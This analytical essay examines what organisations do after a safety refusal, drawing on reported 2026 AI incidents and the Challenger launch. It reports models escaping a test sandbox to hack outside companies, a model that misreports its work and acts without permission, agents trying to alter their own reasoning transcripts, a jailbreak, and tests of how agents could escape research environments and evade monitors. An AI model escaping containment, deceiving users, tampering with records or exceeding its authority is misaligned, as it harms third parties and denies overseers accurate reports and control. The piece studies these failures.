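The day after that post, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models included a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. Hugging Face had already reported an attack by an autonomous AI agent.

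The incident happened while OpenAI was running ordinary tests of what the models could do. The models had not been refused release and moved to internal use instead. The incident still matters to the argument because it shows that a model can harm people outside the company before the company releases it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compared it to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers.

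The break-in also shows that an unreleased model can be more dangerous than the product made from it. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off because it expected the sandbox to contain the models and wanted to see their full ability. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for the public at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI was assessing its own protections, but if it is right, customers were using a safer version than the one it was testing internally.

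Anthropic reported a similar problem in July, saying that Claude models had hacked three companies during testing while running without the safety monitoring and screening programs it uses on public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports both companies' admissions. These Claude models were also being tested, so the incidents are further evidence of harm from internal work, but not examples of an organisation shifting to a less-supervised route.

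### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual conference for software developers, OpenAI said it would not go ahead with the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anews' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was also more deceptive, and its reports to users of what it had or had not done were not always true. It acted without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

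Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to the user, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). OpenAI was refusing to release its own product, and the reports do not identify who had the final say. OpenAI had a working release gate if Jain's team could stop a launch that a product team wanted, but the process was self-approval, despite the refusal, if the same executives weighed both sides and decided to wait.

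OpenAI said little about what would happen to the model next. Some outlets reported a cancellation, while *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model*, an Associated Press story in The Siasat Daily, described a delay. A spokesperson said other models would be out soon. Jain spoke of finding the right line between staying within scope and "laziness", meaning a model's tendency to give up when it meets an obstacle. The team seems to be planning to adjust the training, but Jain did not say whether employees would keep using the model in the meantime.

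On the day of the announcement, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models because of a separate incident. It resumed internal use of its "frontier" (most advanced) models on 1 October. If GPT-6.1 Astra was among them, staff began using it again three days after the company had judged it unfit for public release.

The reasons for the refusal would also have applied to internal use, since a model that exceeds its authority does so for engineers too. Internal use would count as a shift to a less-supervised route only if it was supervised less closely than a public release would have been. If OpenAI put the model through its blocking evaluation and watched every task for the same faults, employees used it under scrutiny at least as close as a public release would have had. If OpenAI let them use it because its standard for internal use is lower, this would be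 the clearest case of an AI model shifting to internal use after a refusal. OpenAI has the information to settle this in a brief statement.

### Claude Mythos Preview and limited release

In 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release but gave it to selected partners. This was a narrower release, not internal use, because people outside Anthropic could run the model and notice what it did. It followed a refusal only if someone at Anthropic had first turned down a general release.

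OpenAI planned something similar for part of GPT-6 Astra. It would sell the model widely but at first let only a group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities, then expand access for defensive work. Both arrangements address the concern that the public might misuse a model, because they limit who can use it. They do much less to protect against a model that acts without permission. A partner whose systems the model can reach is as exposed as any customer would be, and perhaps more exposed if the partner has given the model a harder task.

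Partners are better placed than the public to report problems to the developer, but the developer chooses them, and they have an interest in keeping their early access. They add some outside scrutiny but don't replace the scrutiny a general release would bring.

### Testing, repair and the pauses of 2026

One objection to this argument is that a company has to run a model to find and fix its faults. OpenAI argues in its July account that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so it gives a few people access, watches them closely and stops if something goes wrong. The long-horizon model's failures turned up this way after earlier evaluations had missed them. A ban on internal use of every refused model would leave developers unable to repair them.

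Testing an unreleased model requires a limited number of people, records of what they find and an end point. Writing most of a company's software with the model is production use, even if the engineers report bugs as they go. The need for testing therefore justifies letting a team run GPT-6.1 Astra to find out why it misreports its work, but not letting hundreds of colleagues use it because it is the fastest model available.

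OpenAI's pauses are better evidence that internal use is not exempt from restrictions. On three occasions in 2026, the company restricted work that no customer would have seen.

| What OpenAI stopped or slowed | When | What the public heard | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-horizon model | No dates published | On 20 July, after access had resumed | Limited access returned, with new monitoring |
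| Development of GPT-6 Astra | August | On 7 August, as it began | OpenAI launched the model in September |
| Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | In late September; the restart on 23 October | Training resumed without internet access |

OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August because its safety framework required safeguards suited to the model's hacking ability before work continued at full speed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing progress on one of its models for that reason. Yet staff had Astra weeks before its launch in early September, so they were probably using it for at least part of the time the public was waiting. OpenAI was still preparing the safeguards and had not refused the release, so this internal use was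 not a shift to a less-supervised route after a refusal.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reach an outside chatbot. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but 20 September fits better with OpenAI's statement that it resumed work on 1 October after 11 days.) OpenAI had promised to restart only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

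Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes how OpenAI used a pause in training to have AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The company had kept a few services connected to the internet for purposes such as logging, and the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one. OpenAI patched software, tightened its network security and decided to train its most advanced models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards. It reported that the agents had found no easy route to the internet that they could use without its monitors detecting them.

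OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October but did not announce the restart until 23 October. During those three weeks it was training and using models that it had publicly said were on hold, and outsiders had little way of knowing. On 29 October, six days after the announcement, the House Democrats' letter still asked OpenAI to keep the pause in place until independent oversight existed.

### Chan and Manning's warning

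On 29 September, the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in Washington that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, though he did not name one. Gioino published his remarks on 2 October.

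The day before, they had published a paper on the risks of AI that speeds up its own development with senior people at the companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The companies' statements also support much of what Chan said. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, OpenAI acknowledged that models in development may not have completed their safety training.

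However, the known examples are narrower than his remark. OpenAI and Anthropic had left safeguards off during tests of hacking ability, where a model that refuses every request would reveal little about what it can do. Those incidents show that the companies trusted their sandboxes too much. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, such as an engineer asking an unreleased model to fix some code. By the time Chan spoke, OpenAI also had, at least on paper, its evaluation before internal use and its monitoring of whole tasks.

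Chan also raised a problem for any developer that relies on such monitoring when he said that the AI tools investigators had used to go through the agents' records after the Hugging Face break-in were "super, super unreliable". Manning said that the agents had tried to alter the transcripts of their own reasoning. OpenAI responded on 29 October, announcing that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. That is encouraging, but the company ran the replay itself, and its engineers already knew what had happened.

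## Customers refused by an AI developer

AI developers can refuse customers by forbidding certain uses in their contracts, training models to turn down requests or closing accounts. Governments can also order developers to cut customers off. A refused customer can usually go elsewhere, because several companies sell models of similar ability and others publish models that anyone can download.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's refusal to lift two limits on military use of Claude. The US Defense Department turned to Anthropic's rivals in 2026, clearly because of the refusal. It is much less clear that these rivals look less closely at the uses Anthropic objected to. There is little evidence about what ordinary customers, malicious users and employees do after a refusal.

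### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for the defence department allowed work that was prohibited for ordinary customers, including offensive hacking and some intelligence collection. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

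Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude, or change or shut down a model once the department had it.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) also called mass domestic surveillance a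 violation of fundamental rights.

The objection to weapons is a safety refusal in the ordinary sense, because the developer judged its product unfit for that use. The objection to surveillance is mainly about civil liberties and, to a lesser extent, safety.

Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He called the concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. In early March, Amodei wrote in a statement published by Anthropic that operational decisions were for the military and that the company's exceptions covered only broad areas of use. Hegseth's deputy for research, Emil Michael, gave a different account in a court declaration later that month, claiming that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company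 in real time for permission to make an exception.

The department had a reasonable point about authority, because voters can remove a government that misuses weapons but not the head of a software company. It could still act on that point by buying from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch away from Claude.

### The designation and the court rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Before the deadline that afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. This label lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems to prevent sabotage or subversion. Noury (2026) reported in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI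 rivals* that the department had never before applied the label to an American firm.

The department's conduct is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo that justified the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

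Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. The district court in California ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The court also found that the designation violated the law it was made under. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models through a back door.

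A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to do work the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that a bad motive was not required.

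The California findings about back doors don't rule out Katsas's concern, which is about training. A developer can train its next model to refuse a task. But the California record also shows that the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for use, so their tests would have to miss such a change.

The dispute was still open in late November. According to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

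For now, the department can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it on department work. Even the California court accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. The two cases are about whether it could also punish Anthropic for refusing. Swarm had no such power over the FCC. Other AI companies now know the consequences Anthropic faced for its refusal.

### The new suppliers

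On the day of the designation, Altman announced an agreement between OpenAI and the department. On 1 May the department announced deals to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Noury lists seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) adds Oracle.

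Michael himself linked the deals to the refusal. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) quotes him as saying that once the department learned one partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted", it made sure it had several providers.

ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August. As of 11 September, the Defense Department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The break was not total. The California ruling cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

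### Whether the new terms are weaker

OpenAI published extracts from its contract, so they can be set beside Anthropic's rules.

| Subject | Anthropic's rules for the department | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Banned | The model may not independently direct them where law or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance banned | Intentional domestic surveillance banned, including with purchased personal data |
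| Control after delivery | None | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards |
| Who can check | Anthropic cannot see the department's requests | OpenAI staff with security clearance take part |

OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic's ban applied whatever the department's policy was, but OpenAI's clause applies only where a rule already requires a human, so it does not forbid a weapon from acting alone if the department's policy allows it. OpenAI argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that later policy changes would not loosen the contract, because it refers to the rules as they stood at signing. However, the published extracts cite a dated version only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

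OpenAI relies more on a practical barrier. Its models run only in the cloud, and it says fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. That is a good argument about a drone that must work offline, but a weapon that stays connected could in principle take instructions from a data centre.

OpenAI's surveillance terms are closer to Anthropic's, and go further in one respect. The first version OpenAI published banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March it added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including through data bought from brokers. This is wider than a ban on mass surveillance. The department also agreed that its intelligence agencies would need a separate contract. But the new clause covers only intentional surveillance, and one of Anthropic's worries was that the model would collect more than its user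 intended.

OpenAI's terms provide stronger supervision than Anthropic's if they work as described. Anthropic had a promise it could not check, while OpenAI says it can verify compliance with software that screens how the department uses the model. OpenAI can also end the contract after a breach. It has not published the whole contract, and The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that the limits hold.

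Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, later reported on records showing that the military wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. This could mean a model that helps with anything, or just one that doesn't refuse ordinary military work. The request also doesn't establish what OpenAI agreed to. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a more mundane problem with refusals in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests and Anthropic had to help fix this.

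Much less is known about the other suppliers. Newsmax's source said one agreement calls for human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously. A source told the Los Angeles Times that Nvidia's deal requires use consistent with civil liberties and the law. Michael told CNBC that guardrails were negotiable and that companies had different views on them. Hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive that week to refuse all classified work, because harmful uses could happen without their knowledge.

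The department's move meets some of the conditions for shifting to a less-supervised route, but not clearly all of them. A supplier refused, and the department went to others because of it. Whether it then carried on the refused activity is unknown. Anthropic said in February that its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission, and OpenAI said the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Anthropic had been willing to support most of the work that moved. The move would be a clear shift if the department used a rival's model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance under looser checks, but no public evidence shows that it has.

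### Customers who lost Claude Fable 5

On a Friday evening in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days.

The apparent reason was a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, which officials feared would give people access to Fable's hacking abilities. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems. The administration had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, but Anthropic had not done so. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result in effect an arbitrary licensing regime, with no formal tests or agreed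 thresholds.

No published data show what Fable's users switched to. The model had been out for only a few days, so many probably went back to what they had used before. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 was an easy substitute and, as Techzine notes, already handled the sensitive topics that Fable refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was another option.

Even good figures on switching would be hard to interpret. Someone who started a payroll program with Fable and finished it with Opus 4.8 was not evading anything, because the government had no objection to payroll programs and the older model was less capable. The relevant users are those who wanted Fable for hacking. According to Techzine, Anthropic said the reported exploit also worked on GPT-5.5. If so, those users could have tried the same thing there, perhaps with less success. Only the developers could count such attempts, by comparing their records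 from before and during the suspension.

Switching would not necessarily have defeated the order's purpose either. If officials wanted a few weeks to repair government systems, the order helped them as long as attackers had to use weaker models during that time.

### Malicious users who try another model

AI companies publish reports on the criminals, hackers and propagandists they find among their users. The reports usually end with the company closing the accounts. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. Anthropic banned the accounts, but a company can't see what a person does after a ban, so it has little way of knowing whether the person moved to a competitor.

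OpenAI's February 2026 threat report describes a rare case in which a refused user came back. In October 2025 someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to edit a status report, from which OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

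This case nearly meets all four conditions for a shift. The model had refused the plan, the user apparently pursued it anyway, and OpenAI could no longer watch or stop the work. But officials sometimes exaggerate in status reports, and little is known about how closely anyone supervised the other tools.

OpenAI's October 2025 report also describes groups that used several companies' models. That alone does not show that they switched after a refusal, because people combine tools for many reasons and may never have been refused. One good case also does not show how much displacement there is overall. Measuring that would require a count of everyone the companies turned away.

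### Open-weight models

A refused user who moves to another commercial service may be refused again. The user can avoid this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot close an account or see what the user asks, and people with enough skill can often remove the safeguards.

How long a refusal can keep an ability from a customer therefore depends partly on how far open models trail the best commercial ones. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap in general ability at roughly four to eight months, though the gap for hacking may be different. Techzine, commenting on the Fable suspension, argued that an open model of similar ability would arrive in months or perhaps years, and that American restrictions would then have little effect.

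A delay of several months still has some value if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses a new model can find. Many users will be delayed longer than that, because large open models need expensive hardware and some expertise. A state agency has both, so a refusal probably delays an amateur longer than a government.

### Employees who use unapproved tools

An employer may approve one AI tool and forbid others, often to keep confidential information away from outside companies. An employee who pastes a customer list into a personal chatbot account bypasses any checks the employer has.

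In 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees surveyed about their use of AI admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, including uploading sensitive information to free public tools. More than half said they had hidden their use of AI or presented AI-generated work as their own. The figures are self-reported, and some employees may have been reluctant to admit to breaking rules.

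The result is good evidence that unapproved use is common, but not that it follows refusals. An employee who broke a policy may have asked for a tool and been turned down, may have known the tool was banned and never asked, or may not have known the rule. Only about 40% of employees said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, so in many workplaces there may have been nobody to ask.

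To find shifts to less-supervised routes, researchers would need employers' records of which requests for AI tools they refused and what those employees used afterwards. An employee who kept using a forbidden tool would be defying the employer rather than shifting to another route. A closer case would be an employee who was refused a tool for company use and then did the same work through a client's account, under the client's looser rules.

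## Why organisations shift after a refusal

After a refusal, an organisation can compare what it would gain by shifting to a less-supervised route with what it would gain by fixing its plan and asking again. It often stands to gain more by shifting, even if it expects to be caught and fined. But few decisions depend on this comparison alone. Managers may also be short of time, convinced that the reviewers are wrong, or so used to a danger that they no longer notice it. All three applied on the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, when managers reversed their own engineers' advice not to fly.

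### The incentive to move

The sum needs seven quantities. The values below are invented, except that the penalty matches the $900,000 Swarm agreed to pay.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value (money in millions) |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of going ahead now | 10 |
| C | Cost of moving to another route | 0.5 |
| q | Chance of being caught | 0.9 |
| F | Penalty if caught | 0.9 |
| a | Chance that a repaired application succeeds | 0.8 |
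| D | Cost of the delay | 3 |
| R | Cost of the repair | 0.5 |

Shifting is worth V − C − qF. A company that repairs its plan pays R whatever happens, and has a chance a of getting the value of the activity minus the cost of the delay, so reapplying is worth a(V − D) − R. Giving up is worth zero. Shifting therefore pays when

V − C − qF > a(V − D) − R, and V − C − qF > 0.

In the example, shifting yields 10 − 0.5 − 0.81 = 8.69, and reapplying yields 0.8 × 7 − 0.5 = 5.1. The company would shift despite a 90% chance of being caught. Reapplying would be the better choice only if the penalty exceeded about 4.9, more than five times its present size.

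Rearranging the first inequality shows where that figure comes from. As long as reapplying is worth more than giving up, the penalty deters only if

F > [(1 − a)V + aD + R − C] / q.

The top line adds the risk of a second refusal, the expected cost of waiting and the cost of repair, all of which the company avoids by moving, and subtracts the cost of the move. The total here is 4.4, of which waiting accounts for 2.4. If reviewers could answer at once, a penalty of about 2.2 would be enough to deter the move. With the wait included and a 30% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 14.7, which is more than the whole activity is worth.

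Many shifts are lawful, so F is zero for them. The company in the example would then move even if repair were free and instant, as long as it put the chance of a second refusal above one in twenty.

The model leaves out reputation, although a company could count lost customers or later approvals as part of F. It also leaves out conscience, which stops some people however much they stand to gain, and the danger of the activity itself. Suppose the refused activity has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident that would cost the company 40 million, and that repair would remove this danger. The expected loss of 4 million lowers the value of shifting to 4.69 million, below that of reapplying. A company that thinks its reviewers are wrong will leave this loss out. However careful its managers are, the calculation also excludes any harm to bystanders that the company never has to pay for.

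The model also treats an organisation as one person who knows everything and bears all the consequences. The Challenger decision involved two organisations, and the people in them knew different things.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Two solid-fuel booster rockets helped lift the shuttle. They came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them. The Presidential Commission's 1986 report on the accident quotes the participants' testimony at length, so the night's events are known almost hour by hour.

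On 27 January NASA postponed that day's launch to 9:38 the next morning because of crosswinds. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) by then. Thiokol's engineers were alarmed, because the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). On that flight, in January 1985, hot gas had blown past the first ring in both boosters and blackened the grease between the rings. Cold makes the rubber stiffer, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed too slowly, the second might not seal at all.

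At 8:45 that evening, engineers and managers at three sites began a conference call. Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, asked Thiokol's programme manager, Joe Kilminster, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch either.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed Thiokol's reading of the data. Someone pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had also leaked, at 75°F. When the others asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he could not; he had been trying to get the test data since October.

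Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot, until they saw nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then decided among themselves. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not.

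At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line, said the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Kilminster faxed a signed recommendation. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, kept arguing with the NASA managers there and told them he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

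Later that night Mulloy and Reinartz called Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. They warned him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but said nothing about the O-rings. Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

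Thiokol's first answer was in practice a refusal, because NASA required the company to certify its boosters as ready and Hardy had said he would not go against Thiokol's advice. The launch is only a partial example of shifting, because Thiokol withdrew its own refusal and no other authority took over the decision. It resembles a shift because fewer people ended up examining the risk. Four managers decided in private, and the officials who could have reviewed the reversal never heard of it. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly later criticised the private discussion as an unethical way to decide.

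### Deadline pressure

A deadline makes delay more damaging and limits how long people can examine the evidence. Thiokol's engineers were still drawing charts that evening and had one night to justify a temperature limit that nobody had set before.

NASA often postponed launches, so the deadline is only part of the explanation. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) notes that NASA delayed this flight three times and the previous one seven times. Thiokol had first suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. But a 53°F limit would have applied to later flights too, and Mulloy told the commission that under such a rule NASA might not have been able to launch until April. Accepting Thiokol's reason for waiting might therefore have delayed launches by months, far longer than the day NASA spent waiting for the wind to drop.

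The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring of model tests reportedly faced the same kind of pressure when the executives responded by pointing to the release date. The employees said the company added no security measures, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of a *New York Times* article. Months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

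These were warnings from staff, not a refusal, and closer monitoring might not have prevented the break-in. But the reply, as reported, did not dispute that the monitoring was inadequate.

### Belief that the gate is mistaken

Mulloy and Hardy seem to have honestly believed that Thiokol's engineers were wrong, and they had some grounds. The leak at 75°F suggested that cold was not the main cause. In two tests at 30°F an O-ring had sealed in time, though in a test device rather than a real joint. The coldest previous flight had been at 53°F, and nobody had shown that the seals failed at that temperature.

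A manager who thinks the reviewers made a mistake sees their refusal as an obstacle rather than as evidence of danger. In the invented example, the company shifts to a less-supervised route because it puts the chance of an accident at zero. It would have reapplied if it had put the chance at one in ten.

At Thiokol, Marshall's confidence also reversed the burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol couldn't prove this, and Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible because five of the joints held even on the fatal flight.

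McDonald could see why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but he pointed out that Reinartz himself believed the boosters were qualified only down to 40°F, and the forecast was well below that. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still 55°F. McDonald called this reading "asinine", because such a large mass of fuel would hardly cool even after hours of extreme cold. Marshall may have been right that Thiokol had set the wrong limit, but a more lenient one could still have ruled out the launch.

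An organisation can also deny that the reviewers have any right to decide. Uber argued that California's permit rules did not cover its cars, and Hegseth argued that no supplier should have a veto over his department. People who believe this may see switching to a less-supervised route as correcting a mistake about authority rather than evading a safety decision. They may be right about who has authority, but that does not reduce the risk.

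### Responsibility split between partners

When two organisations share a decision, each can treat the other's agreement as the safeguard. Hardy left the decision to Thiokol, the contractor, by promising not to overrule it. Lund heard that Marshall's experts were appalled and began to wonder what he had missed. So Marshall was relying on Thiokol's judgement just as Thiokol was losing confidence in it. At five the next morning, Marshall's director, William Lucas, asked what had happened. Mulloy and Reinartz told him that the issue was resolved and showed him Thiokol's signed fax.

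The partners were also unequal, because Thiokol depended on NASA's business. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging and "to accommodate a major customer". Mason testified that the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him. McDonald testified that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol itself had asked for the break. Both men could be describing the same conversation, since a supplier can tell what an appalled customer wants without being given an order.

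Responsibility was divided inside NASA too. Mulloy considered the O-rings a matter for his own level of management, because the launch broke no written rule and the issue had been settled. Lucas said it was not his job to report to Aldrich. Both men relied on the management structure to justify their positions, so nobody in overall charge of the launch knew about the dispute. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, Murati avoided this kind of failure by asking the colleague whose approval Altman had cited.

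### Safety staff without authority

NASA had staff whose job was to catch safety problems, but nobody invited them to the teleconference before the Challenger launch, and none of them was on the team that managed the countdown. The Presidential Commission heard many hours of testimony before it noticed that no witness had mentioned them.

At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of the hardware. His workforce shrank as flights became more frequent. Staff in this position get their information and resources from the people they are supposed to check, and can do little more than advise them. The Marshall staff also had too little capacity for routine work that might have helped. NASA had found one damaged O-ring in the joints between booster segments in the shuttle's first nine flights, but more than half the missions from the tenth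 to the twenty-fifth had such damage. Nobody had assembled the data, although the head of the Marshall office told the commission that once someone did, it "just jumps off the page at you".

More independence would not have been enough. Vaughan points out that NASA's outside safety overseers were independent but inspected infrequently, and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers had already classed as serious. Formal permission to object is not enough either. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble, but the board found that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

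In AI companies too, safety researchers may depend on others to act on what they find. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post quoted in the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

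On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company.

OpenAI replied the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI's research leaders described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered. They also said that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising them, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

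OpenAI did not say what the three had done, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The company may have had good reasons to keep the details private. Neither account suggests that the three had refused approval for anything, so the dismissals are not evidence of a shift, but they show how much a safety researcher without a veto depends on the company's trust.

### Small departures that become normal

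By January 1986 Marshall's managers had seen O-ring damage many times. Vaughan reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found the same sequence repeating:

1. A shuttle came back with unexpected damage, which looked like a sign of danger.
2. Officials formally acknowledged the problem.
3. Engineers analysed the evidence.
4. Officials formally accepted the damage as a tolerable risk.
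5. The shuttle flew again, and its safe return made the new level of damage the standard for the next decision.

Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how engineers and managers at NASA came, over the years, to accept damage that would once have alarmed them. They made each decision together, and each seemed reasonable compared with the one before.

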